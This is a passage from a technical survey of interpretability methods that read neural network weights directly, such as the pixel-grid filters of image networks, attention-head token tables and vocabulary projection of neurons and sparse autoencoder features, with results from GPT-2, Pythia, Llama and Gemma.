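On photographs of toys reduced to 27 × 27 pixels, the typical error in a pixel's recovered position was 9.25 pixels with 10 images, 1.68 with 100 and 1.13 with 2,000. The recovered layout may still be rotated or mirrored, so it was aligned with the true grid before the error was measured. With MNIST, pixels near the border had to be left out because they are almost always blank and so have no useful correlations.

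Earlier researchers had conjectured that learning the grid would take an enormous amount of information. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the logarithm of the number of ways to order 400 pixels is only about 2,000, which suggests that a few thousand images should be enough. Even fewer were enough, partly because each set of images provides a correlation for every pair of pixels, or 79,800 correlations for 400 pixels.

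Their method needs a sample of images, but trained weights might sometimes replace the images. If a fully connected network has learned smooth patterns, neighboring pixels have similar weights in most neurons, and the same four steps could probably find the grid from those similarities. As with the token rows, training on real inputs would have left this information in the weights.

### One layer up

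AlexNet's first layer holds fewer than 35,000 of its 60 million weights. Each of the second layer's 256 filters has 5 × 5 × 48 weights. The 5 × 5 part is still a spatial grid, but 48 channels, each the output of a first-layer filter, replace the three colors, so one can't draw the filter as a color image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, noted that researchers mostly limited such pictures to the first layer, "where projections to pixel space are possible".

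The numbering of these channels is also arbitrary. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives the general rule for a network in which layer i multiplies its input by W_i and then applies a nonlinearity to each unit separately. One can replace each W_i with

P_iᵀ W_i P_{i−1},

where every P is a matrix that reorders units, and the network still computes the same function. Only the first and last P must leave the order alone, because they apply to the pixels and the class labels.

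In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) tried to make the weights between these unnamed channels readable in InceptionV1, a later image network. The weights between one input channel and one output channel form a small grid that is easy to draw, but the drawing means little unless you know what the two channels respond to.

To find out, they mainly use feature visualization. A program starts with an image, often random noise, runs the network on it and changes the pixels slightly so that the chosen channel responds more strongly. After many repetitions, the image might show a curve or a wheel. Voss and colleagues compare these images to the variable names an engineer makes up while reconstructing a program from its compiled code.

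InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars. The weights at each position of its filter form a direction in the space of input channels, and feature visualization can turn each direction into an image. The grid of these images shows windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones.

This procedure uses no photographs, but it does use the pixel grid and many runs of the network. In the terms used earlier, it requires observed behavior but no sample of inputs. Zeiler and Fergus mention that an optimized image doesn't show how much an input can vary before the response disappears. They used patterns from the training set instead, which requires a sample of inputs.

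Voss and colleagues also describe two methods that show the weights more directly. One compresses the input channels into three groups and displays them as red, green and blue. This reveals spatial patterns, but the colors are arbitrary, and Voss and colleagues say the method is little help in understanding what the weights do in the larger model.

The other method multiplies the weights of neighboring layers, ignoring the nonlinearities between them, to connect a channel directly to channels in earlier layers. For one neuron that responds to black-and-white centers, this showed that its inputs together test for a lack of color in the center.

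The multiplication can also hide a connection. Suppose a neuron detects boundaries by adding the outputs of two units. Fine texture on the left excites the first unit and inhibits the second. The products of the weights are then +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so fine texture on the left seems irrelevant. In the network, the nonlinearity sets the inhibited unit's output to zero, so the texture does excite the neuron. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors. Two of the remedies they suggest, computing the effect for a particular image or across many, again require sample images.

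*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a method it calls "data-free" to assign descriptions to directions in the deeper weights of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. To check that the descriptions fit, the paper retrieves the images closest to each direction from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images. An AI model rated the matches and gave consistently high scores in the final four layers, especially the last.

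### Digits from eigenvectors

The bilinear layers of Pearce and colleagues avoid this trouble with nonlinearities, because their output in any direction u is xᵀQx, where x is the embedded image and Q comes from the weights. Splitting Q into its eigenvectors e_i, with eigenvalues λ_i, gives

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (e_i · x)².

Each term involves only one eigenvector, so an analyst can study them one at a time. If E is the embedding matrix and p is the list of pixel values, then x = Ep and e_i · x = (Eᵀe_i) · p. The vector Eᵀe_i has one number per pixel, and these numbers form a picture when arranged in the 28 × 28 grid of an MNIST image. Reversing all the signs in the picture doesn't change the term's value, because the term squares e_i · x.

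For the digit 5, a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The two largest positive eigenvalues correspond to patterns for the top stroke in different positions, and the next two to patterns for the bottom part. Patterns with negative eigenvalues count against the digit. For a 4, the strongest negative pattern is a stroke that would turn it into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the main patterns are edges such as the gap between trouser legs. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

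The pictures can also reveal faults such as overfitting. When the training images had no random noise added, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the border. Pearce and colleagues used these patterns to construct a mask that made the network misclassify the digit when added to an image. They built the mask without running the network, though they used image statistics to restrict it to pixels that were rarely active.

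Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle by Stephen Casper. A network outputs "true" if an image closely resembles one particular handwritten 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise, and the task is to find this rule. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear version of the network and took the difference between its two outputs as u. One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target digit.

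This result came from the weights without a sample, but like the top stroke of the 5, it depended on both the pixel grid and the output labels. The grid and the labels can partly make up for each other. For example, if someone swapped the labels of 3 and 5, a person looking at the pictures would probably notice, because the patterns under "3" would resemble parts of a 5. Noticing the swap requires both the pixel grid and knowledge of what digits look like.

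A wrong label is harder to catch when the pictures are less clear. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text. One had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset with four kinds of vehicles and six kinds of animals. Ahmed renumbered its outputs, which did not change its 82% accuracy. Claude still found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 formed a group, but it named them according to the dataset's usual order. It mistook the airplane output for the bird output and was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted.

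Deeper networks raise a further difficulty, because the input and output of a middle layer are neither pixels nor labels. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) extended the bilinear approach to three layers and trained a network to read house numbers in street photographs with about 85% accuracy. Because the network's first two layers turned out to be nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, and found recognizable digits.

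Not every deep network will be this close to linear. For the middle layers of language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations. They still computed the eigenvectors from the weights, but the choice of which output directions to explain depended on a dataset.

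## Reading attention heads and neurons through token embeddings

We can draw the first-layer filters of an image network because their weights multiply pixels. A language model starts from token embeddings, so the natural way to display its first-layer weights is as a list of token scores. For a neuron with input weights w_in, the product W_E w_in gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores 1, 0.9, 0 and 0.1 in the four-word example came from this product.

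Reading an attention head takes more steps because a head relates several tokens to each other. Elhage and colleagues worked out these steps for small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. Like theirs, the account below leaves out normalization and, for the most part, token positions.

### Two tables for each head

In a model with no layers, the table W_E W_U contains all the logits. With one layer of heads, the logits at position i are

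e_i W_U + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij · e_j W_V W_O W_U,

where e_i is the embedding of the token at position i. The sum over h covers the heads, each with its own coefficients and matrices. A head “attends” to position j when a_ij is large.

Two tables describe each head, and both have a row and a column for every token.

- *The output table* is W_E W_V W_O W_U. Its rows are the tokens a head may attend to, and its columns are the tokens that may come next. Each entry is the amount that the head adds to the column token's logit when it attends fully to the row token.
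- *The attention table* is W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ. Its rows are present tokens and its columns are the tokens to attend to. A high entry means that the head tends to attend to the column token from the row token. The softmax function turns these scores into the coefficients a_ij.

Elhage and colleagues call these products the OV circuit and the QK circuit. They write them in reverse order, as W_U W_OV W_E and W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, because they treat vectors as columns.

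For example, if a head passes on the vector it attends to without changing it, and W_U is the transpose of W_E, the output table for the same four words contains the dot products between their vectors.

| Attended token | cat | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| car | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| bus | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

A head with this table roughly copies the tokens it attends to. If it attends to an animal, it makes animals more likely to come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a real table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest values.

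Elhage and colleagues combined the two tables to read off triples of an earlier token, the present token and the next one, such as “keep … in mind”. Some of these triples are mistakes. Suppose a head attends to “keep” from both “in” and “at”, and that attending to “keep” raises the logits of “mind” and “bay”. This helps with “keep in mind” and “keep at bay”. But the output table doesn't depend on the present token, so the head also makes “keep … in bay” and “keep … at mind” more likely. They found many such errors, which they call bugs, by looking at the tables.

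Copying was by far the most common behavior. Elhage and colleagues counted copying heads using the eigenvalues of the output table. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted combination of tokens that raises the logits of the same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree. The measure isn't perfect. In the four-word table, the nonzero eigenvalues are 2 and 1.64, both positive, yet attending to "dog" raises "cat" more than "dog". They mention worse cases, in which all eigenvalues are positive but some tokens lower their own logits.

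Copying is also a partial exception to the dependence on token labels. Shuffling the rows and columns of a table in the same way leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. An analyst without the token labels could still use the eigenvalues to count the copying heads, as long as each row stood for the same token as the column with the same number.

Most other entries can't be understood without labels, and for some the labels aren't enough. One large entry that Elhage and colleagues list has “Israel” as the earlier token, “K” as the present token and “nes” as the next. A reader probably needs to know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset to understand it. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling triples into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions. This is sensible, but autocompletions come from what people write and search for, so the analyst is then using information about which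 words occur together.

Their paper describes making parameters “meaningful by contextualizing them” as a core challenge of the field, and presents multiplication by the token matrices as the way to do so. The method was still in use in 2025, when *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* based its analysis of small models on both matrices.

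### The same numbers as running single tokens

Starting a calculation from W_E gives the same output table as feeding in every token separately. Multiplying W_E by a list of 50,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at a token's index gives that token's embedding. Stacking these lists for all tokens gives the identity matrix, and the identity matrix times W_E is W_E.

In a text with only one token, each head has only one position to attend to, so the coefficient is 1 and the head adds exactly that token's row of its output table to the logits. If we run the one-layer model on all 50,000 one-token texts and record what a head adds each time, we get that head's whole output table. An attention score depends on two tokens, so the attention table contains the scores that the head would compute in all 2.5 billion two-token texts.

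Whether someone has run a forward pass depends partly on how the term is defined, because running the 50,000 one-token texts as a batch involves the same multiplications as multiplying the matrices. In a model with no layers, the table W_E W_U is a complete record of what the model does on every possible input, so someone who rejected all evidence from behavior would have to reject this table as well.

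This analysis still differs from ordinary testing. Nobody has to choose texts, so the table has no sampling bias. It covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens so rare that a large corpus might not contain them. The analyst also examines one head's contribution rather than the model's final output.

The most important difference is that the heads' tables and W_E W_U can be used to analyze longer texts, while a behavior test on one-token texts would reveal little about them. In a one-layer attention model, the formula for the logits applies to texts of any length, and these matrices supply all the numbers in it apart from the effects of position. So one can work out the model's output on a text without ever running the model on it. This is possible because we know from the architecture, without any data, how the model combines its inputs.

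The tables still don't show which texts occur, and Elhage and colleagues note that this kind of model has the usual difficulties with correlated inputs. For example, an entry may be zero only because another head attends to the same token and has the same effect.

### Word pieces in GPT-2's first layer

The calculation is also exact in the first attention layer of a full-sized model, since nothing has yet changed the embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to study how GPT-2 small joins pieces of words. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits “sapiens” into “ sap” and “iens”, and neither piece means much alone. Researchers believe early layers combine such pieces, partly by attending from the second piece to the first.

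GPT-2 adds a position embedding p_i to the token embedding e_i and then normalizes. If we fold the fixed parts of the normalization into the weights, the first layer receives the vector (e_i + p_i)/σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of e_i + p_i. Let W = W_Q W_Kᵀ, and let b be a vector of biases in the head. The attention score from position i to position j then expands into six terms.

| Term | What it depends on |
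|---|---|
| e_i W e_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | both tokens |
| p_i W p_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | both positions |
| p_i W e_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | present position, attended token |
| e_i W p_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | present token, attended position |
| b e_jᵀ / σ_j | attended token |
| b p_jᵀ / σ_j | attended position |

The term that depends on both tokens is the attention table with normalization included. When Kamoda and colleagues set the present token to “iens” and ranked all 50,257 tokens by this term, the top two in head 7 were “ sap” and “Al”, which form “sapiens” and “Aliens” when joined to it. For “ Jackson”, the top five included “ Peter”, “ Jesse” and “ Michael”.

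To see which of the 12 heads do this in general, they compared the scores with counts of adjacent tokens in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 if the tokens that most often come before a given token have the highest scores, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the counts. Head 7 had the highest average, at 0.88. Head 1's average was only 0.40, because it mainly attends to copies of the current token.

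The terms that involve only positions favor nearby tokens, which also helps join the pieces of a word. When Kamoda and colleagues ran GPT-2 on real text to check this, head 7 behaved as expected at position 500, but head 1 didn't because its strong preference for identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

The six terms come from the weights alone, but the ranking of the heads also uses a sample of text. Anyone who knows English can see that “ sap” and “iens” belong together. Nobody can check 2.5 billion pairs this way, so the ranking uses the word counts instead.

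Embeddings contain some information about word frequency. Kamoda and colleagues found that the rarer a token is in OpenWebText, the more the numbers within its embedding tend to vary (rank correlation −0.63). In head 7, rare tokens also tend to have a higher value of b e_jᵀ/σ_j, so they attract more attention whatever the present token is.

The method covers only one layer and relies on learned position embeddings and on bias terms, which the linear layers of newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lack. It doesn't explain what keeps the model from joining a token to the one before it when both are complete words.

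### Heads in later layers

From the second layer on, a head receives embeddings that earlier layers have added to. Elhage and colleagues describe a type of second-layer head, called an induction head, for which the simple attention table would be misleading. Suppose a tokenizer splits “Dursley” into “D”, “urs” and “ley”, and the text later reaches another “D”. An induction head attends from the new “D” to the earlier “urs” and makes “urs” more likely to come next. It also does this in repeated sequences of random tokens, so the behavior can't come from a special relation between the embeddings of “D” and “urs”.

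What happens is that a first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies information about it. The stream at “urs” therefore also contains information about the “D” before it, and the induction head matches the new “D” with that. One can put this into a table by inserting the first-layer head's W_V W_O into the product:

W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ (W_E W_V W_O)ᵀ,

where W_Q and W_K belong to the induction head. This is still a product of weights, but it describes the model only where the first-layer head attends to the previous token. That is easy to establish for a head that attends by position. In general, where the earlier head attends depends on the text. The number of such products also grows quickly with depth. To find out which ones they could ignore, Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model repeatedly and removed groups of terms.

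MLPs, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are an even greater obstacle because their nonlinear function prevents multiplying the matrices on either side of it. In a one-layer transformer, the products W_E w_in and W_E W_V W_O w_in measure how much each token excites a neuron, either directly or through a head. The method is not exact for later layers.

To account for the first MLP, researchers have run every token through it and used the outputs in place of W_E. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this substitution suits GPT-2 small, which uses the same matrix for W_E and W_U. The researchers subtracted the original embeddings from the residual stream right after the first MLP and ran the model on 3,000 documents. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers did no worse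 without the original embeddings.

They call the MLP's output for a token that token's effective embedding, and describe it as “purely a function of the input token” because they switch off attention when they compute it. This uses no text, so it still covers the whole vocabulary and avoids relying on a sample. But the MLP is nonlinear, so the only way to get the 50,000 effective embeddings is to run that layer on 50,000 vectors, which makes running the tokens part of the method. They also based their choice of the effective embedding on data, namely the loss on those documents.

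### Three results from 2022 and 2023

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like “When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to” with “Mary”. They found three heads that seemed to copy names to the output. To check this, they took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_V W_O and by W_U, and normalized the result. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The vectors came from whole sentences, so they could include context added by the first attention layer. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) adapted the test to number sequences by looking for the next number instead of the same name.

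McDougall and colleagues studied a head with the opposite effect. After “All's fair in love and”, earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict “love” again, and head 7 in layer 10 lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for “war”. In an output table made from effective embeddings, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten tokens the head would suppress most when attending to them. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The table was a fairly good guide to what the head does on real text. However, its exceptions included many of the most common words, such as “of”, “the” and “to”, and the 84.70% figure gives these the same weight as rare word fragments.

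The attention table was harder to construct, because the head attends to tokens that the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues represented each predicted token by its column of W_U and each attended token by its effective embedding. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the highest score in a token's row was its match with itself. The researchers say that this idealized setup doesn't fully represent how the head works.

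Their test on real text supports this caution. They removed everything the head did except suppressing tokens the model was predicting, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities, or 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss. They identified the predicted tokens by running the model. When they instead restricted the head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, to columns of W_U, they recovered only 25% of its effect, or 61% after an adjustment.

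Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for attention heads that turn “Monday” into “Tuesday” or “1” into “2”. They ran tokens from eight kinds of ordered lists through the first MLP, then multiplied the results by each head's W_V W_O and by W_U. They call a head a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it gives the next item on the list a higher score than any other item from that list. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

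Gould and colleagues call this finding "behavioral evidence", although they ran no text to obtain it. The description seems fair, because the test feeds in tokens and records what comes out.

Gould and colleagues then ran Pythia-1.4B on random texts to see when its strongest successor head was useful. Succession accounted for only 38% of the head's reduction in loss. In other cases the head helped with acronyms, copied earlier tokens or favored later items on a list. Some of these uses might also have been visible in the full output table, which has a row for every word, but the test covered only days, months, numbers and similar lists that they had chosen in advance.

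An output table also doesn't show where a head attends. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched three models of about a billion parameters for heads that attend to the current token, as successor heads do. In OLMo and OLMoE, the top candidates did this at least 78% of the time. The top candidate in Pythia 1B put 91% of its attention on the previous token and 7% on the current one.

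Another problem in later layers is that some directions of the residual stream may rarely be used, and the weights alone don't show which ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore gives more weight to directions along which real data vary more when it compares the matrices of different heads.

### Choosing pairs of words

Elhelo and Geva turned such single tests into a general method, MAPS, and applied it to every head in six models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 70B. They chose 20 relations, such as country to capital, verb to past tense and English to Spanish, and collected pairs of words for each. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word ranks within a cutoff in the first word's row of the output table. The cutoff is usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head that scores at least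 15% counts as implementing the relation.

Random matrices almost never reached this threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. In the other models, no random matrices did. So the scores reflect something the heads have learned and can't be due only to similarities between embeddings.

To check the scores against behavior, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as “This is a document about England” and recorded how often each head promoted the right word, “London” in this case. They did this once with the head's attention restricted to the word itself and once with normal attention. These are the correlations across heads in Llama-3.1 8B:

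| Relation | Attention restricted to the word | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| First letter of a word | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Last letter of a word | 0.67 | 0.36 |

With restricted attention, the run is close to the single-token calculation behind the table. If the stream did not change between the embedding and the head, the correlation would be nearly perfect by construction. The high values in this column therefore mainly show that later layers still contain the token's information in a similar form. Normal attention is the harder test because the head can draw on other words. Most correlations stayed high in Llama-3.1 8B, but some dropped more in Pythia and GPT-2 xl. The correlation for copying in Pythia 12B fell from 0.89 to 0.60.

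The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on naming capitals fell from 97% to 0% when Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest scores for that relation, up to 150 of them. Removing random heads left it at 95%, and removing the capital heads barely changed accuracy on unrelated tasks. Removing the highest-scoring heads for copying had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 100% to 68%. MAPS also identified the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, along with 25 others that perform similar operations.

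These results show that token tables can identify heads that matter for a model's behavior on text. But the analysis used quite a lot of information about inputs. The word pairs came from Wikidata, ChatGPT and earlier datasets, and the words for the copying test came from a list of the 10,000 most frequent English words. Elhelo and Geva also ran the embeddings through the first MLP for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where they skipped this step because the results were better without it.

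A second version of MAPS needs no chosen pairs. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings grow most when multiplied by W_V W_O, lists the top five outputs for each, and has the language model GPT-4o describe any pattern, using knowledge of words that a human reader would otherwise have to supply. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o reported a pattern for 60 to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, and for 20 to 60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of the cases compared, it agreed with human judges about whether there was a pattern.

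The low figures for early layers probably come from the output side of the table, since the input side is most accurate there. A head in an early layer mostly supplies later layers with information, which needn't resemble a prediction of the next token, so multiplying its output by W_U may produce a list of unrelated words. Elhelo and Geva suggest much the same explanation. They add that MAPS can't describe operations that can't be expressed as pairs of single tokens, such as those involving idioms or positions.

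## Reading what a component writes through the unembedding

Multiplying an attention head's output by W_U gives a table of tokens. A neuron has one vector of output weights, w_out, so the same multiplication gives a single list with one score per token. Researchers usually look at the ten to fifty tokens with the highest scores and treat them as what the neuron promotes. This method is called vocabulary projection. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among six standard ways to find the part of a model responsible for some behavior.

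### A fixed score and a changing coefficient

A neuron with activation n adds n · w_out to the residual stream. If u_t is the column of W_U for token t, this changes the token's logit by

n · (w_out · u_t),

leaving normalization aside. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treat the two factors separately. The score w_out · u_t comes from the weights and is the same for every text, while n depends on the text. Together they multiply the token's probability by exp(n × score), before the model rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, with a score of 0.5 and an activation of 2, the token becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token with a score of 0.

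As with early attention heads, the formula covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output and leaves out what later layers do with its contribution.

To test whether people can make sense of such lists, Geva and colleagues took ten random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's list included “drinks”, “coffee”, “tea”, “soda” and “sushi”. The students matched 37% of GPT-2's tokens and 55.1% of WikiLM's to a pattern. They also found patterns in random vectors with the same mean and spread, but these covered only 16% and 22.7% of the tokens.

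For WikiLM, the students had the token table and a dictionary definition or Wikipedia description of each word, and they were told to search the web for unfamiliar words. One neuron's list included “front”, “ahead”, “rear” and “prior”, and the definition supplied for “prior” was the head of a religious order. The annotator used knowledge of English to group it with the words for positions anyway.

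Geva and colleagues also used the lists to make GPT-2's output less toxic. They searched the lists for words such as “safe” and “thank”, chose ten neurons in under five minutes, and fixed their activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and the model became slightly worse at predicting text. The specific words on the lists mattered, since the share fell only to 52.7% with ten random neurons whose lists a toxicity filter rated as harmless.

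However, a neuron's list of top tokens doesn't show whether the neuron raises or lowers them, because n can be negative. GPT-2's nonlinear function allows small negative activations, and Geva and colleagues sometimes found neurons with negative activations among the ten most influential in a layer. In models like Llama 3, where each neuron multiplies two results, n can be a large positive or negative number.

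A reader can also infer the wrong function from an accurate list. Some neurons in the last layers promote rare words and other unlikely tokens. When Geva and colleagues ran the models on text, these neurons were active mostly on very short inputs or when the next token was easy to guess. Geva and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the model keep a prediction it has already made, because promoting very low-ranked tokens leaves the top of the ranking unchanged.

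### All the weights in token coordinates

Dar and colleagues extended vocabulary projection to every weight matrix in the model. Output weights are the easy case, since the model itself multiplies the stream by W_U. Input weights need a further step. In GPT-2, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so we can write E for W_U, with d rows and one column per token. Let E′ be a right inverse of E, which means that EE′ is the identity matrix. For any stream vector x and input weights w,

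x · w = x E E′ w = (xE) · (E′w).

The two factors are lists of token scores, the first for the stream and the second for the neuron. The neuron's response is the sum, over all tokens, of the product of the two scores. For an attention head, the same rewriting gives the tables E′W_V W_O E and E′W_Q W_Kᵀ E′ᵀ, with one entry for each pair of tokens. The rewriting is exact in any layer if one ignores normalization and biases, even where the stream no longer consists of plain embeddings.

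The derivation therefore calls for E′, and the standard choice is a matrix called the pseudo-inverse. In practice, Dar and colleagues use the transpose Eᵀ, which gives the dot product of w with each token's embedding. For the four-word example and the neuron with input weights (1, 0), the two methods give these scores:

| | cat | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
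| Pseudo-inverse | 0.555 | 0.494 | −0.055 | 0.006 |

Suppose the stream contains the vector for "car", (0, 1). The vector's token scores are 0, 0.1, 1 and 0.9, and the neuron's true response to it is 0. Multiplying each score by the matching entry in the second row and adding the products gives 0, apart from rounding. Doing the same with the first row gives 0.18, because the transpose doesn't correct for the overlap between the embeddings.

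Dar and colleagues accept this error because a person can read only the top few of 50,000 scores, and those few should represent the vector well. To compare the two methods, they drew 300 random vectors, set all but the 1,000 largest token scores to zero, and checked how well the remaining scores reproduced the original dot products. The transpose got a similarity of 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse only 0.10, probably because the pseudo-inverse relies on many small scores canceling each other.

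The transpose isn't always better than the pseudo-inverse. On real stream vectors from GPT-2 medium, the pseudo-inverse did about as well, and it did better when many more tokens were kept. In GPT-2 large it was ahead at most settings, though erratically. So a list made with the transpose is a practical summary of the weights, and the exact derivation doesn't guarantee that the list is right.

The framework also leaves out biases and normalization. Dar and colleagues argue that normalization changes only the length of an update, not its direction. That isn't quite true of LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates and scales each one by a learned weight. Geva and colleagues had compared the lists with and without LayerNorm and found that the top 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average, so most lists would keep their general topic but lose some of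 their tokens.

Much of Dar and colleagues' evidence for the framework consists of examples. In GPT-2 medium, one head pairs “On” with “ behalf” and another pairs “ Marshall” with “Marsh”. Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand from 384, so the examples don't show how many heads are readable.

They also trained the last three layers of GPT-2 base to tell positive from negative film reviews, then projected the weight changes. Projecting many of these changes gave words such as “amazing”, “masterpiece” and “incompetence”. This worked for the weights that take information from the stream, but not for w_out and W_O, which write to it, probably because the retrained model ended in a sentiment classifier instead of W_U, so its last layers no longer had to write anything that resembled a token.

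### Comparing models that share a vocabulary

Two models trained from different random starting points have unrelated coordinates, so comparing their weights number by number is pointless. Multiplying each model's weights by its own E gives vectors with one entry per token, in the same order for both models. Rotating a model's stream doesn't change these entries. The comparison only requires both models to number the tokens in the same way, so the tokens' names aren't needed.

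Dar and colleagues tried this on versions of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, trained from different random seeds.

1. They projected the weight vectors of two models into token scores.
2. They computed the correlation between every vector in one model and every vector in the other.
3. They averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers.
4. They used an algorithm that assigns each layer of one model to one layer of the other so that the total correlation is as high as possible.

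For every type of weight, layers tended to match the layer with the same number. Without the projection, the matches looked random, as one would expect if the models' coordinates are unrelated. The matches found with the projection are more informative, because they show that layers at similar depths in separately trained models relate to the vocabulary in similar ways. They don't show that a person would interpret any particular list correctly.

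A second experiment, called stitching, joined parts of two models. If v is a stream vector from model A, then

v E_A E_B⁺

converts it for model B. The first matrix turns the vector into token scores, and the second, the pseudo-inverse of B's matrix, turns the scores into B's coordinates. Dar and colleagues used the exact pseudo-inverse here because nobody had to read the scores. They passed vectors from GPT-2 medium to the three retrained layers of GPT-2 base and tested the combination on IMDB, a collection of film reviews.

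With 3 of 11 random seeds, the stitched model reached roughly 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With the other eight, it did not do significantly better than guessing. So the shared vocabulary can carry useful information from one model to another, but unreliably. The conversion itself needed no training, although the three layers had been trained on labeled reviews.

### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

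Each neuron has two lists of tokens, those it responds to and those it promotes. Dar and colleagues found that a neuron's two lists are more alike than randomly paired lists. However, only about 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium had 100-token lists that overlapped by at least 15%, and the examples they print come from this group.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies both projections to sparse autoencoder features. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it activates, and decoder weights, which it adds to the stream. Multiplying the encoder weights by W_Eᵀ gives the tokens the feature responds to. Normalizing the decoder weights and multiplying them by W_U gives the tokens the feature promotes.

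They call a feature semantic if its list passes three tests: the top ten tokens have similar spellings, their embeddings have similar directions, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoffs for decoder lists are the median values in a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The spelling test is the only one that requires the token table, and it favors lists of related word forms, such as "Trust", "trusted" and "distrust".

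In Google's Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of features were semantic on the output side. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end, and the input side showed a similar U-shape. In Llama-3.1 8B, the share on the output side rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while the share on the input side was very high at first and negligible after the first third of the model.

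This difference probably arises mainly because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for W_E and W_U, whereas Llama-3.1 has separate ones. In Gemma-2, a feature that recognizes "ice" can appear to promote "ice", especially since the encoder and decoder weights of its features often point in similar directions. The high share in Gemma-2's first layers may therefore come largely from features that recognize input tokens. In Llama-3.1, analyzing an early layer with W_U, as most vocabulary projection does, would miss nearly all the readable features.

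To test the output lists, Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time while running Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each feature, they used a text that activates it strongly and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. They compared this with the change from removing a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Depending on the layer, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

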